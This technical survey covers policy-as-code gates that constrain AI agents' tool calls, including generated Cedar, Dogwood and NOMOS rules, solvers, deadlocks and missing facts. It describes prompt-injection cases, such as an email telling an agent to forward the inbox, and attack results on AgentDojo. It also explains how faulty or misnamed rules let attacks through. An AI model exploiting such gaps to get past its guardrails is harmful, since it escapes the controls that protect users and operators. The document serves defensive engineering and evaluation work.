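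The same AWS article describes a newer version of the authoring service that splits a document into single requirements and sets aside those that a rule can't express before translating the rest. For example, "Act in the customer's best interest" doesn't mention a tool or argument. Redacting a number from a text would require changing the call, but a rule can only allow or block it. A ban on weekend transfers can't be expressed either, because the rule language has no way to get the day of the week. AWS filters out these requirements early because a model might otherwise write a rule that passes validation but enforces something else.

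The newer service writes its rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose conditions can also refer to the agent's earlier calls. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's analysis tools don't support such conditions. The checks AWS describes for this version cover syntax and names, as in the first of the two stages above. AWS warns that a rule that passes validation may not mean what its author intended. The service returns each rule next to its source sentence so that a person can compare them.

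### Generated rules for a medical agent

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a language model to check the rules as well as to write them. Their "hard critic" is a program that checks syntax and agreement with the schema, and looks for conflicts and rules with no real content. Their "soft critic" is a model that judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. In the experiment, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules and could retry up to three times after an error from the hard critic. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the soft critic and made a second pass to verify its first judgment.

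The rules were for agents that work with electronic medical records in the benchmark MedAgentBench. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had written one for an earlier study, using GPT-5.2 and a hazard analysis. The policy contained 88 rules, of which they programmed 23 by hand. Mondl and colleagues ran the whole policy through their loop. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 translate further restrictions that were in the earlier study's code but not in the policy text. They then replayed recorded runs of the agents and counted how many the rules would have blocked.

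The recordings came from three setups. "Raw" agents sent web requests directly, other agents had a separate tool for each kind of request, and a third group had these tools plus the hand-coded rules. The last column below follows from the two before it:

| Tasks | Setup | All runs blocked | Runs with a write attempt blocked | Other runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | raw | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
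| original | separate tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| original | hand-coded rules | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |
| adversarial | raw | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 | 2 of 16 |
| adversarial | separate tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 | 8 of 17 |
| adversarial | hand-coded rules | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 | 10 of 17 |

The original tasks are ordinary medical work, yet the rules blocked all 89 raw runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Two rules probably caused most of these blocks. One requires the agent to restate who the patient is before a write, and the other requires confirmation. Each fired 416 times across the replays, more often than any other rule. The benchmark doesn't require either step, so the recorded runs probably don't include them.

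A live agent could have responded to the block by restating the patient's details, asking for confirmation and trying again. A recording can't do that, so a replay doesn't show whether an agent could still do its job under these rules. Mondl and colleagues therefore measured coverage, meaning how much of the policy the rules enforce, and did not measure usefulness.

Coverage is easy to maximise, though, because a single rule that forbids every call would have blocked all 300 original runs. The hard critic should reject that rule, but it has no grounds to reject a confirmation rule that stops every write, because that rule's condition is consistent.

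Mondl and colleagues state that the setup's design makes it impossible for a run without a write to be blocked, but their own figures include 94 blocked runs without a write in one setup. Some of the rules evidently apply to reading as well. One rule, which appears to limit the number of queries, fired 139 times.

The third setup gives the clearest evidence that the generated rules cover matters the hand-coded ones leave out. Its agents committed no violations by Hong and colleagues' count, which includes only the 23 hand-coded rules, but the generated rules still blocked more than half of their original runs. The replays do not show how many of the 88 rules the model translated correctly. In them, 15 rules from the policy text and 14 from the program code denied at least one call, but a mistranslated rule can also deny calls.

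The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two critics. Mondl and colleagues consider the soft critic essential, because developers tend to switch off protection that gets in the way too often and a syntax checker can't detect overly strict rules. Block rates on ordinary tasks were high, so it's unclear how well their soft critic detected such rules.

### Fixing the target before the model writes the rules

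*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks draft rules against what the organisation wants. AutoCedar first builds a target from the policy text and has a reviewer approve its parts. A model writes the rules only after that, and it can't change the target to make them pass.

A target consists of floors and ceilings. A floor describes requests that the rules must allow, and a ceiling limits what they may allow:

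Floor ⊆ Allowed ⊆ Ceiling

In the running example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Members of the band and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, and the app denies everything the document doesn't mention. Let B mean that the user belongs to the album's band, D that the user is the producer and E that the track is under embargo. The target for downloads is then:

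- Floor for band members: B ∧ ¬E
- Floor for the producer: D ∧ ¬E
- Ceiling: (B ∧ ¬E) ∨ (D ∧ ¬E)

The floors together equal the ceiling, so the rules must allow exactly these downloads. If the document didn't say whether its list was complete, AutoCedar would ask the reviewer. If the reviewer said it wasn't, the ceiling would be just ¬E, and the rules could allow or deny a fan's download of a track that isn't under embargo.

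A language model proposes one small condition for each requirement, such as "the user is the producer". A solver confirms that the condition can be true, can be false and never causes an error. The reviewer, who can be a person or a language model, then compares the condition with the source sentence and never has to judge a whole target. An ordinary program joins the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. If the conditions for a floor contradict each other, AutoCedar reports a smallest set of conflicting conditions. The contradiction then goes back for review, whereas in finished Cedar rules the forbid rule would simply have overridden the permit rule.

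During the writing phase, the solver compares each draft with every floor and ceiling. Vatsa and colleagues demonstrate this by deleting the embargo rule from a correct draft. The solver's counterexample is a request by a producer outside the band to download a track under embargo. AutoCedar puts this request into a "repair packet" for the model, together with the failed check and an instruction to tighten the rules. If a draft falls short of a floor, the instruction is to loosen them. Given only an error message, a model might loosen rules that already allow too much. In a run on the requirements for a conference management system, the first draft stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. After one repair packet, the second draft passed all 79 checks.

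Vatsa and colleagues also built CedarBench, a collection of 221 tasks that each come with a schema and a finished target. GPT-5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both reached the target in every task, for less than five cents per task. GPT-5.5 needed an average of 1.67 drafts and Haiku needed 2.51. This shows that a model can satisfy a correct target, but a real team has to create the target first.

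A second test covers that step. It has 200 written requirements, each with a reference set of rules that the systems didn't see. Both methods used the same model, GPT-6-Luna, and the same schemas:

| Method | Rule sets completed | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| direct generation | 200 | 132 (66.0%) |
| AutoCedar | 197 | 178 (89.0%) |

The other 19 rule sets that AutoCedar completed passed all of its own checks. The solver had correctly proved that they agreed with their targets, but the target was wrong in every case. In 17 of them, a floor required the rules to allow something that the reference denied.

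Vatsa and colleagues point out that for targets AutoCedar builds itself, joining the floors would already give a valid set of rules that passes every check. The final drafting step therefore can't add much accuracy in this test, so the gain of 23 percentage points must come mainly from splitting the text into small conditions and reviewing them before anyone writes the rules.

A language model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications, so they are more explicit than most company documents and, in that respect, easier. Another test used 316 requests derived from real requirements for course registration, conference management and health records, and the systems also had to write their own schemas. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its rules decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 of those correctly. Most of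 its errors came from the health records, where its schema defined actions and resources too broadly to keep distinctions the rules needed.

In these tests a model acted as the reviewer. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers, but 14 participants compared its rules with directly generated ones and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers.

### Rules written for a single task

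Some agents get new rules for every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach against prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in an email or a web page. A model reads the user's request and writes rules that allow only the calls the task needs. The model proposes updates to the rules as the agent gets more information.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The rules first allow only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes to allow the tools for both. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this instruction misleads the model, it may propose a rule that allows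 sending emails.

Progent therefore uses the Z3 solver to compare each proposed rule set with the current one, much like the comparison of two versions in the previous section. If the new set allows nothing that the current one blocks, Progent applies the update automatically. If the verdict is "more permissive" or "incomparable", the update needs approval. An update that adds a permission therefore needs approval even if it removes several others.

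In tests on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, only 6% of the updates needed approval, which is few enough for a person to review each one. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful as before.

The solver's verdicts blocked nothing in that test, however, because Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The reduction to 2.5% came from the initial rules, which the model wrote before it had read any untrusted text. When Progent denied all expansions, security improved slightly further, and when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. The solver is useful because it identifies which updates the approver should look at, but it doesn't determine whether an expansion is justified.

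Fixed rules can also make generated ones ineffective. Progent lets an organisation set general rules that apply to every task and take precedence over the model's. In the AgentDojo test, these general rules allowed common read-only tools without restriction, so any rule the model wrote for such a tool had no effect, even if it limited the agent to a single sender's emails.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that Progent also comes with a type checker and a tool that finds rules with overlapping conditions. If an allow rule and a forbid rule overlap, Progent applies the forbid rule. The paper still describes hand-written Progent rules as error-prone. It also criticises the update mechanism for depending on prompts and recommends that a separate model evaluate each update. The solver already limits the damage a misled model can do, but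 a second model might help with the expansions, which require judging what the task needs.

### Rules mined from logs

Mined rules come from records of past calls rather than from a policy text. Mondl and colleagues cite AgentGuardian (2026) as a system that learns access rules from agents' recorded runs. A mined allow rule is never a contradiction if the program requires it to match at least one recorded call.

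The harder problem is deciding how far to generalise from a log like the one in the first section, where all the refunds came from one agent and were under $200. A solver can't determine whether the rule should be about the agent or the amount, but it can produce calls that the two rules would treat differently, such as a $300 refund by the same agent and a $100 refund by another. A person who decides these two cases chooses between the rules without having to read them.

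Logs also contain mistakes. If someone once approved a $5,000 refund by accident, a mining program may treat such refunds as normal. Comparing the mined rules with a fixed requirement, such as the previous section's $1,000 limit on refunds without a manager's approval, would reveal the mistake, much as a ceiling does in AutoCedar. A team that mines its logs every night could also use Progent's comparison and apply new rules automatically only if they narrow what the agent may do.

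### What a solver adds to the model's own review

Asking a model to check its own rules takes less work than setting up a schema and a solver. Vatsa and colleagues provide some evidence on whether that would be enough. They gave GPT-5.5, at a low reasoning setting, 100 CedarBench tasks under four conditions:

| What the model received | Targets reached | Average violations left per task |
|---|---|---|
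| schema and requirements, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| schema and target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| the solver's unprocessed output, repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 |
| repair packets, repeated attempts | 100 | 0.00 |

A model that could read the exact target still missed it in 16 tasks, usually by a small margin. It missed 6 when given the solver's output and none when given the repair packets. But the model had only one attempt in the first two conditions, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In another test, GPT-5.5 wrote both the schema and the rules without any feedback, and the number of tasks with a valid result rose from 155 to 199 of 221 when it had three attempts. A fairer comparison would let the model reread and revise its own draft several times without a solver. None of these studies includes that comparison, and a stronger model might well close much of the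 gap.

The solver has other advantages, however good the model is. It covers every possible request, including combinations nobody thought of, and gives the same answer each time. It also takes only the rules as input. In Progent's email example, a reviewing model that reads the stranger's instruction might be fooled by it, as the first model was. The email can't change the solver's finding that the update adds a permission, because the solver doesn't process the email.

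The model's review is needed to check the meaning of the text, but it is far from reliable at this. The 19 wrong targets in AutoCedar's test had all passed a model's review, and the solver could not detect the error. The album example shows how small such an error can be. If the schema gives each user a role and the rule requires the role "band member", members of any band can download the album. The rule is valid, sometimes true and sometimes false, and it conflicts with nothing. To notice the fault, a reviewer has to know that the musician meant her own band.

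## Rules that are consistent but cannot work with the available tools

The faulty album rule from the previous section works, but it lets the wrong people download. An inoperable rule can pass the same logical checks and still halt the agent, or never take effect, because of what the agent's tools can and can't do. One example is the rule from Yu and colleagues in the first section, which blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users.

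### Why a solver accepts the authentication rule

In the benchmark τ²-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service conversations under a written policy. The retail policy tells the agent to start by finding the customer's user ID from either an email address or a name and zip code. A language model turned this instruction into the rule "block every tool while the user is not authenticated".

Let U mean that the user is authenticated. The rule's condition is ¬U, which can be true and can be false, so it is neither a tautology nor a contradiction. If a solver looks for a call that gets past the rule, it finds one immediately by setting U to true. But U is false at the start of every conversation, and only a successful lookup can make it true:

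| | Lookup tools | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rule, U false | blocked | blocked |
| Draft rule, U true | allowed | allowed |
| Repaired rule, U false | allowed | blocked |
| Repaired rule, U true | allowed | allowed |

Under the draft rule, the agent starts in the first row of the table and can never leave it. The solver's solution is in the second row, because the solver can set U to any value, just as it can set the amount of a refund. To find the fault, a checker needs information about which tools can make U true. Tool schemas don't normally include this, since they list a tool's arguments and their types but not what a call changes.

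### How NOMOS builds a rule

Yu and colleagues supply that information in a hand-made table. Their compiler, NOMOS, turns a written policy into rules in four passes. A program first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause, which is the only pass that uses a model. Another program checks the proposals and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. The last pass writes the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, along with a log of every repair and rejection.

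A proposed rule consists of one condition and a list of tools to guard. The condition has to come from a fixed vocabulary, which has 34 entries for the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom domains. People prepare this vocabulary in advance. Each condition has a small program that evaluates it and an entry in two tables:

- *Enable* lists the tools that can clear the condition, so that the rule stops blocking. For "the user is not authenticated", these are `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`.
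- *Reads* lists the arguments that the condition inspects. "The cabin is basic economy" reads `reservation_id`, for example.

The model can only complete "block when … holds" with one of these conditions. An earlier version let the model write rules freely, and some of them blocked exactly what the policy permitted. The fixed vocabulary eliminated that mistake. The model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, processes the policy five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that a majority of the runs produce.

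### Six structural checks

The first check looks for rules that block the tool needed to satisfy them. It removes any tool in the rule's *Enable* entry from the list of guarded tools. In the authentication rule, it removes the two lookup tools and leaves ten others guarded, including those that cancel an order or change an address. The customer still has to authenticate before the agent can use those ten, as the policy requires.

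The second check uses the benchmark's list of tools that change data and removes all other tools from any rule that requires the customer's confirmation. This repairs the airline rule from the first section that required confirmation even to check a flight's status.

Next, NOMOS compares the *Reads* entry with the arguments in the tool schema. If a tool accepts none of the arguments that the condition inspects, the condition can't be evaluated sensibly for that tool, and in the τ²-bench domains the rule would block it permanently. NOMOS therefore removes the tool from the rule. For example, it removed the tools for changing an address and a payment method from a retail rule about collecting all the items to be changed, because neither tool takes a list of items. The rule still applied to two other tools. The eight airline candidates with this fault had no tools left, so NOMOS rejected them.

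The fourth check rejects a rule if *Enable* lists tools that could clear its condition but the agent has none of them. For instance, the model proposed an authentication rule for the airline agent, which has no tool for authenticating anyone, so the rule would have blocked the tools it covers forever. Rejecting such a rule is right only if the agent is supposed to lack the tool. If someone forgot to connect it, the tool should be added and the rule kept, so a person should read the log of rejections.

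A rule can also guard "*", meaning every tool. NOMOS accepts this for conditions that sensibly apply to all tools, such as authentication. For other conditions, it rejects the rule if it can't narrow "*" to particular tools.

The sixth check looks for rules that place contradictory conditions on the same tool. Suppose one retail rule blocks returns unless the order is "delivered" and another blocks them unless it is "pending". An order has only one status, so the agent could never process a return. A solver would also find this fault if it were given the one-status constraint. When NOMOS loads a rule file with such a pair, it removes the tool from both rules. The agent can then process returns again, but without the protection of either rule's status check.

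The first five checks found the following faults in the rules the model proposed:

| Fault | Result | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocks the tool that would clear it | repaired | 0 | 4 |
| requires confirmation for read-only tools | repaired | 5 | 0 |
| reads an argument the tool lacks | repaired, or rejected if no tool is left | 8 | 1 |
| no available tool can clear it | rejected | 5 | 0 |
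| unscoped wildcard | rejected | 11 | 2 |
| total | | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

After the checks, NOMOS merged duplicates and dropped four candidates that had too few votes, leaving ten airline rules and five retail rules. None of the rejected candidates named a tool that didn't exist, so a check only for invented tool names would have caught none of them.

The percentages overstate how many different mistakes the model made. The candidates come from five runs over the same text, so a mistake made in every run counts five times. For example, five of the eight airline candidates with a missing argument applied the travel insurance clause to the tool that changes flights. The 36 faulty candidates may reflect far fewer distinct errors. But a majority vote can't remove errors that recur in every run.

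Yu and colleagues also had a frontier model, accessed over an API, propose rules for the airline policy. Six of its 91 candidate rules read an argument that the tool lacked, and five of those applied the insurance clause to the tool for changing baggage. The other fault, which the smaller model also made, was a rule that required authentication although no tool could provide it. This rule guarded all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call. The compiler accepted it, and the gate, the program that enforces the rules, dropped it only because the gate repeats most of the checks whenever it loads a rule file. The frontier model appears to have made fewer mistakes than the smaller one, but that rule alone would have disabled the agent.

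### What the model's rules look like without the checks

To see what each check contributes, Yu and colleagues collected a new set of 69 airline and 46 retail candidates and compiled it repeatedly with different checks switched off. They counted a rule as inoperable if it blocks the only tools that could clear it, if no tool in the domain could clear it, or if a guarded tool lacks the argument that the rule's condition reads.

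| Checks switched off | Inoperable airline rules | Inoperable retail rules |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| rule blocks the tool that would clear it | 0 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| missing arguments | 3 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| no tool can clear the condition | 1 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| all checks and the vote | 8 of 14 | 3 of 5 |

The inoperable retail rule in the second line is the authentication rule, which won the majority vote despite its fault. Without the check on confirmations, the airline agent again needed approval for eight read-only tools. The approval rule is not in the table because it still works, though it would be annoying.

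The zeros in the first line are almost guaranteed, because "inoperable" is defined by the same three faults that the checks remove. The more informative result is in the last line, where more than half of the unchecked rules in each domain could not work, although the retail figure is based on only five rules. Switching off one check at a time produced four inoperable airline rules in total, compared with eight when everything was off, probably because some candidates had several faults and the vote had removed others.

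A rule can also work with the available tools but have the wrong scope. When only the wildcard check was off, the airline set gained a rule about eligibility for compensation. NOMOS expanded the rule's asterisk to every tool, then kept the three that accept the relevant argument. The rule therefore applied to flight bookings and a tool for reading user details, neither of which the policy clause mentions.

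This comparison counts faulty rules but doesn't measure how they affect an agent's work. In a separate test, agents worked under the ten airline and five retail rules that had passed all the checks. The share of data-changing calls that broke the encoded clauses fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. With the rules, the airline agent's task completion rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, and the retail agent's fell from 52.4% to 50.2%. Both changes in completion rate are small enough to be due to chance. The agents could therefore still do their jobs about as well as before, which would have been impossible for the retail agent under the original authentication rule.

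### When a fact is missing

The gate checks conditions against facts it has collected from tool results and the user's messages. It doesn't use the agent's claims, so an injected instruction can't get a payment approved by making the agent say that the user agreed to it. But this also means the gate often lacks a fact it needs, for example because the agent hasn't looked up the reservation yet.

NOMOS has two types of rule, which have opposite effects when the fact they depend on is missing. A precondition blocks a tool until its condition holds, so the tool stays blocked, which engineers call fail-closed. A forbidden rule blocks a tool only while its condition holds, so the call goes through without warning (fail-open).

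The airline's ban on changing basic economy flights is a "forbidden" rule. If the gate has no record of the cabin class, it can't establish that the ticket is basic economy, so it lets the change through. A precondition such as "the cabin is known to be something other than basic economy" would block the change until the agent had looked up the cabin class. In NOMOS, preconditions are the preferred form for clauses about confirmation and authorization, where letting an action through for lack of information would do the most damage.

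The type of a rule doesn't always reveal how it behaves, because its condition may contain a *not*. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a system called FORGE whose rules are written in Datalog, a query language in which anything that can't be derived from the recorded facts counts as false. Two of their deny rules show the difference:

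- Deny a protected call if it has no approval. With no approval on record, the rule blocks the call.
- Deny an email to an outside address if untrusted text influenced it and it contains a secret. With no record of the influence, the rule lets the email go.

NOMOS's authentication rule works like the first of these. It is formally a forbidden rule, but its condition, "not authenticated", is true when the gate has no record of a lookup.

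FORGE reduces the risk of a silent pass by treating each message the model writes as dependent on every message the model had received, even those that made no difference. The unnecessary dependencies may block a harmless email, but missing a real one could leak a secret.

In Cedar, a missing fact can produce an error, and a forbid rule that produces an error doesn't block the call. The blog One Cloud Please gives the example of a forbid rule meant to block connections to an administrators' endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application sends this value only for connections from the administrators' network and otherwise leaves it out. Every connection from elsewhere therefore causes an error, Cedar skips the forbid rule, and a general permit rule lets the connection through. Writing `context has viaAdminNetwork && context.viaAdminNetwork == true` after `unless` fixes this, because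 a missing value then makes the exception false instead of causing an error.

According to Cedar's documentation, its designers considered denying every request that causes an error. They decided against it because an application that works with 100 rules could start denying everything after someone added a faulty 101st. Cedar lists the errors alongside each decision, so an application can still refuse any call that produced one.

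Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *LEANGUARD*. Their gate treats an error as different from "false" and allows a call only if every relevant rule evaluates without one. A missing fact therefore can't cause a call to be allowed, even if a condition contains *not* or *or*. The drawback, which Cedar's designers feared, is that a rule that reads data the application never supplies will block every call it applies to, although somebody is likely to notice the blocked calls.

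### A misnamed argument that disabled a rule

The two kinds of failure mattered when Yu and colleagues moved NOMOS to AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark from the previous section. One condition in the new vocabulary, "the recipient is unknown", reads an argument called `recipient`. The model attached it to the `send_email` tool, which calls its argument `recipients`. In this version of NOMOS, a condition on an absent argument is false, so the rule never applied and every email went through.

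The model made similar mistakes with other tools. In AgentDojo's office tasks, five of the six pairings of a rule with a tool never took effect, and attacks succeeded in 7.7% of tests, about as often as with no rules (7.3%). In the tasks using the messaging service Slack, attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 tests, each time getting past a rule that could not take effect.

Yu and colleagues therefore added a check that compares the arguments again and, where possible, replaces the condition with a broader one, which is met when the user did not name the target of the call. The broader condition checks whichever argument holds the target. On Slack, successful attacks fell from 15 to none, but the agent completed 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%. Slack users often ask an agent to act on a link or a channel that it has to find first, and the broader condition blocks those calls too.

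The schema check from the previous section would catch a misnamed argument in a Cedar rule before deployment. But according to Cedar's documentation, Cedar doesn't repeat this check when it evaluates requests. If a developer renames an argument from `amount` to `total` and nobody validates the rules again, a rule that forbids large amounts can start to fail with an error, and Cedar will then skip it.

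### Whether these checks make a solver unnecessary

Yu and colleagues argue that finding these faults requires no solver, theorem prover or language model. Their argument is convincing for the structural faults they observed in the airline and retail rules. Each check compares short lists of names and takes milliseconds, and a logical analysis without the *Enable* table would have missed the worst fault, which was in the authentication rule.

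The checks can be this simple because the rules are simple. A NOMOS rule has a single condition from the vocabulary, so a model can't write the kind of contradiction that AWS's solver looks for, such as a customer whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". The complicated logic is in the programs that evaluate the conditions. For example, the airline allows a cancellation if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, it is a business ticket, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. NOMOS represents these grounds as one condition, "cancellation ineligible", whereas in Cedar they could be separate atoms in a formula that a solver can analyse. If the programmer of the NOMOS condition had confused *and* with *or*, none of the checks would reveal the mistake.

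Redundancy can be hidden in the same way. Two of the three rules for AgentDojo's banking tasks apply to payments. One blocks a payment if the user hasn't named the recipient and the recipient isn't in the transaction history. The other requires that the user asked for the payment, but its program counts a payment as requested if the user named the recipient or the recipient is in the history. By this description, both rules block the same payments, so the first appears redundant. The overlap does no harm here, but NOMOS can't detect it because it compares the names of conditions. A solver could detect it if the conditions were written as formulas.

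The hand-made tables are another limit. Suppose the shop adds a tool that finds customers by phone number and nobody adds it to *Enable*. The next version of the authentication rule may then block the new tool, leaving customers who can only give a phone number without help. The argument check also passes a tool that accepts any one of the arguments a condition reads, even if the condition needs two. Outsiders can't check the tables for such gaps, because Yu and colleagues have published the enforced rules but not the tables or the programs behind the conditions.

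There is also no reason to think the list of faults is complete. It came from the rules for two customer-service domains, and moving to AgentDojo immediately exposed a new fault, a rule that silently never fires. In the telecom domain, one rule passed every structural check but would have blocked almost all legitimate payment requests. Yu and colleagues discovered this only when they replayed recorded conversations.

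Heavier methods don't solve this problem by themselves. The hard critic of Mondl and colleagues, and the offline checks for contradictions and redundant rules that Palumbo and colleagues describe, would expose the authentication deadlock only if they had information about which tools authenticate a user. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules in Lean for the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench, using a language model to draft them and people to review and correct them by hand. They proved that their gate's decisions follow the formal meaning of the rules. If a rule blocked the lookup tools, the proof would guarantee that the gate enforced that rule.

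A solver would be more useful if it also had the contents of the *Enable* table as facts. NOMOS checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it accepts two rules that each block the tool needed to clear the other.

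## Rules that depend on earlier steps

The same tool call can be harmless or harmful depending on what happened earlier. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that uploads a status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again with the same command. The first upload should go through and the second shouldn't, but no formula over the request alone can separate them, because the two requests are identical. Rules such as "refund only after approval" and "at most one transfer" have the same problem, because a refund call doesn't show whether a supervisor has approved it and a second transfer may look exactly like the first.

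To enforce such rules, the gate has to remember what has happened so far. This memory is its state, and two functions describe how the gate uses it:

decision = f(call, state)

new state = u(state, event)

An event is a call, a result or a message. The function f is an ordinary rule set in which some atoms, such as "the user is authenticated", refer to the state. The solver checks in the earlier sections analyse only f and let the solver pick any state it likes. The function u determines which states can actually occur. What the gate has to store depends on the rule:

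| Rule | What the gate stores |
|---|---|
| refund only after approval | one yes-or-no fact for each charge |
| refund only if the approval is under 30 minutes old | the time of the latest approval for each charge |
| at most one transfer | a counter |
| at most $50,000 in any 12 hours | the amount and time of each recent transfer |
| no upload of confidential data, even from a copy | a label for each file |
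| no outside email that untrusted text has influenced | a graph of which events fed into which others |

Even a rule about a long history may need very little memory. Sankar and colleagues write rules about the past with three operators: PREVIOUS refers to the preceding relevant event, ONCE to any earlier event, and SINCE to a condition that has held without a break since some event. "A supervisor approved the refund and nobody has withdrawn the approval since" is a SINCE rule. A gate can evaluate it with a single bit S, which it updates after each event:

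new S = approved ∨ (old S ∧ ¬withdrawn)

Here "approved" and "withdrawn" describe only the latest event, so the gate never has to reread the history.

### History in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS extended AgentCore Policy to rules of this kind in 2026. These rules use Dogwood, the extension of Cedar described earlier, and AWS states that every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) lists common uses, such as requiring tools to run in a certain order, a person to give approval, or an argument to match the output of an earlier call. One rule in AWS's documentation permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour.

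In an article on generating Dogwood rules, AWS uses a bank's customer-service agent as the example. Refunds over $500 need a supervisor's approval from the last 30 minutes. With the identifiers shortened, the rule is:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m Action::"request_approval"::response{
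    input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The word `response` means that the request for approval must have returned "approved". The `charge_id` line stops an approval for one charge from covering a refund of another. The rule doesn't use up the approval, though, so on its own it would let the agent refund the same charge twice within the half hour. LeanGuard, a system by Sankar and colleagues, avoids this by making each confirmation valid for one call.

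The history covers only the current session. "At most one transfer" therefore means one per session, and a customer who opens a second session starts with an empty history. AWS gives a daily limit across all of a customer's sessions as an example of a rule that the service can't enforce.

InfoQ reported that Cedar's analysis tools don't support conditions that depend on earlier steps, but according to AWS, a team can run a new rule in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a newer AWS service, in preview in December 2026, that uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls a proposed change would block. Recorded calls can be a good test of rules that depend on earlier steps if the recording includes those steps, but they cover only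 sequences that have already happened.

### Attempts or completed actions

The bank's policy also requires the agent to block a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. AWS notes that this wording does not specify whether blocked or failed transfers count toward the total. The generated rule counts all attempts, which AWS considers the safer reading for a cap.

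Under that reading, if the agent mistakenly requests a $60,000 transfer, the gate blocks it but still adds the amount to the total. For the next 12 hours, the gate will block even a $10 transfer.

Counting only completed transfers fails when the agent sends several before the first result arrives, because the gate checks each one against a total that doesn't yet include the others. For single-use operations, LeanGuard records a reservation when it admits a call, before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat the operation while the outcome is unknown. A gate could reserve transfer amounts the same way and release them if the transfer fails.

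AWS recommends stating whether a rule refers to attempts or outcomes. Limits usually refer to attempts, but "only after" rules usually refer to outcomes, because a failed identity check shouldn't allow the next step. AWS also recommends specifying what a limit applies to, since "three transfers per hour" could mean three per caller or three per account.

Whether a cap counts attempted or completed transfers can determine whether it is redundant. Suppose the bank limits each transfer to $10,000 and each session to one completed transfer, and calls run one at a time. A $50,000 cap on completed transfers then never changes a decision. A solver that treats the total as a free number would fail to detect this, because it could set the total to $60,000. Such totals are don't-cares, but the solver needs the update function to establish that they can't occur. A $50,000 cap on attempted transfers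 isn't redundant. A blocked request for $60,000 would count toward it, so the cap would block the next transfer even if the other two limits allowed it.

### Two rules that block each other

Suppose the bank adds these rules:

- Block `request_approval` until the agent has verified the caller's identity.
- Block `verify_identity` until a supervisor has approved the request.

Either rule works on its own. With only the first, for instance, the agent verifies the caller and then asks for approval. Let V mean that the agent has verified the caller and A that a supervisor has approved. Only `verify_identity` can make V true, and only `request_approval` can make A true. With both rules in force, the gate decides as follows:

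| V | A | `verify_identity` | `request_approval` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | blocked | blocked |
| 0 | 1 | allowed | blocked |
| 1 | 0 | blocked | allowed |
| 1 | 1 | allowed | allowed |

Every session starts in the top row and stays there. NOMOS misses this deadlock because it checks each rule separately, and neither rule guards the tool that would satisfy its own condition. Yu and colleagues report that a file with two rules of this kind loads without an error or warning. A solver that can set V and A freely also misses the deadlock, because each tool can run in two of the four rows.

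A short procedure would find the deadlock with the information in NOMOS's *Enable* table:

1. List the facts that are true at the start of a session.
2. Mark each tool whose conditions those facts satisfy.
3. Add the facts that the marked tools can make true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Any tool left unmarked can never run. In the bank's case, the procedure stops immediately with neither tool marked. The procedure marks exactly the tools that can run if each condition only requires certain facts to be true and facts stay true once established. If facts can become false, it may also mark tools that can never run. For example, suppose a refund tool needs both an identity check and an approval, but each cancels the other. The procedure would mark the tool even though the two facts never hold together.

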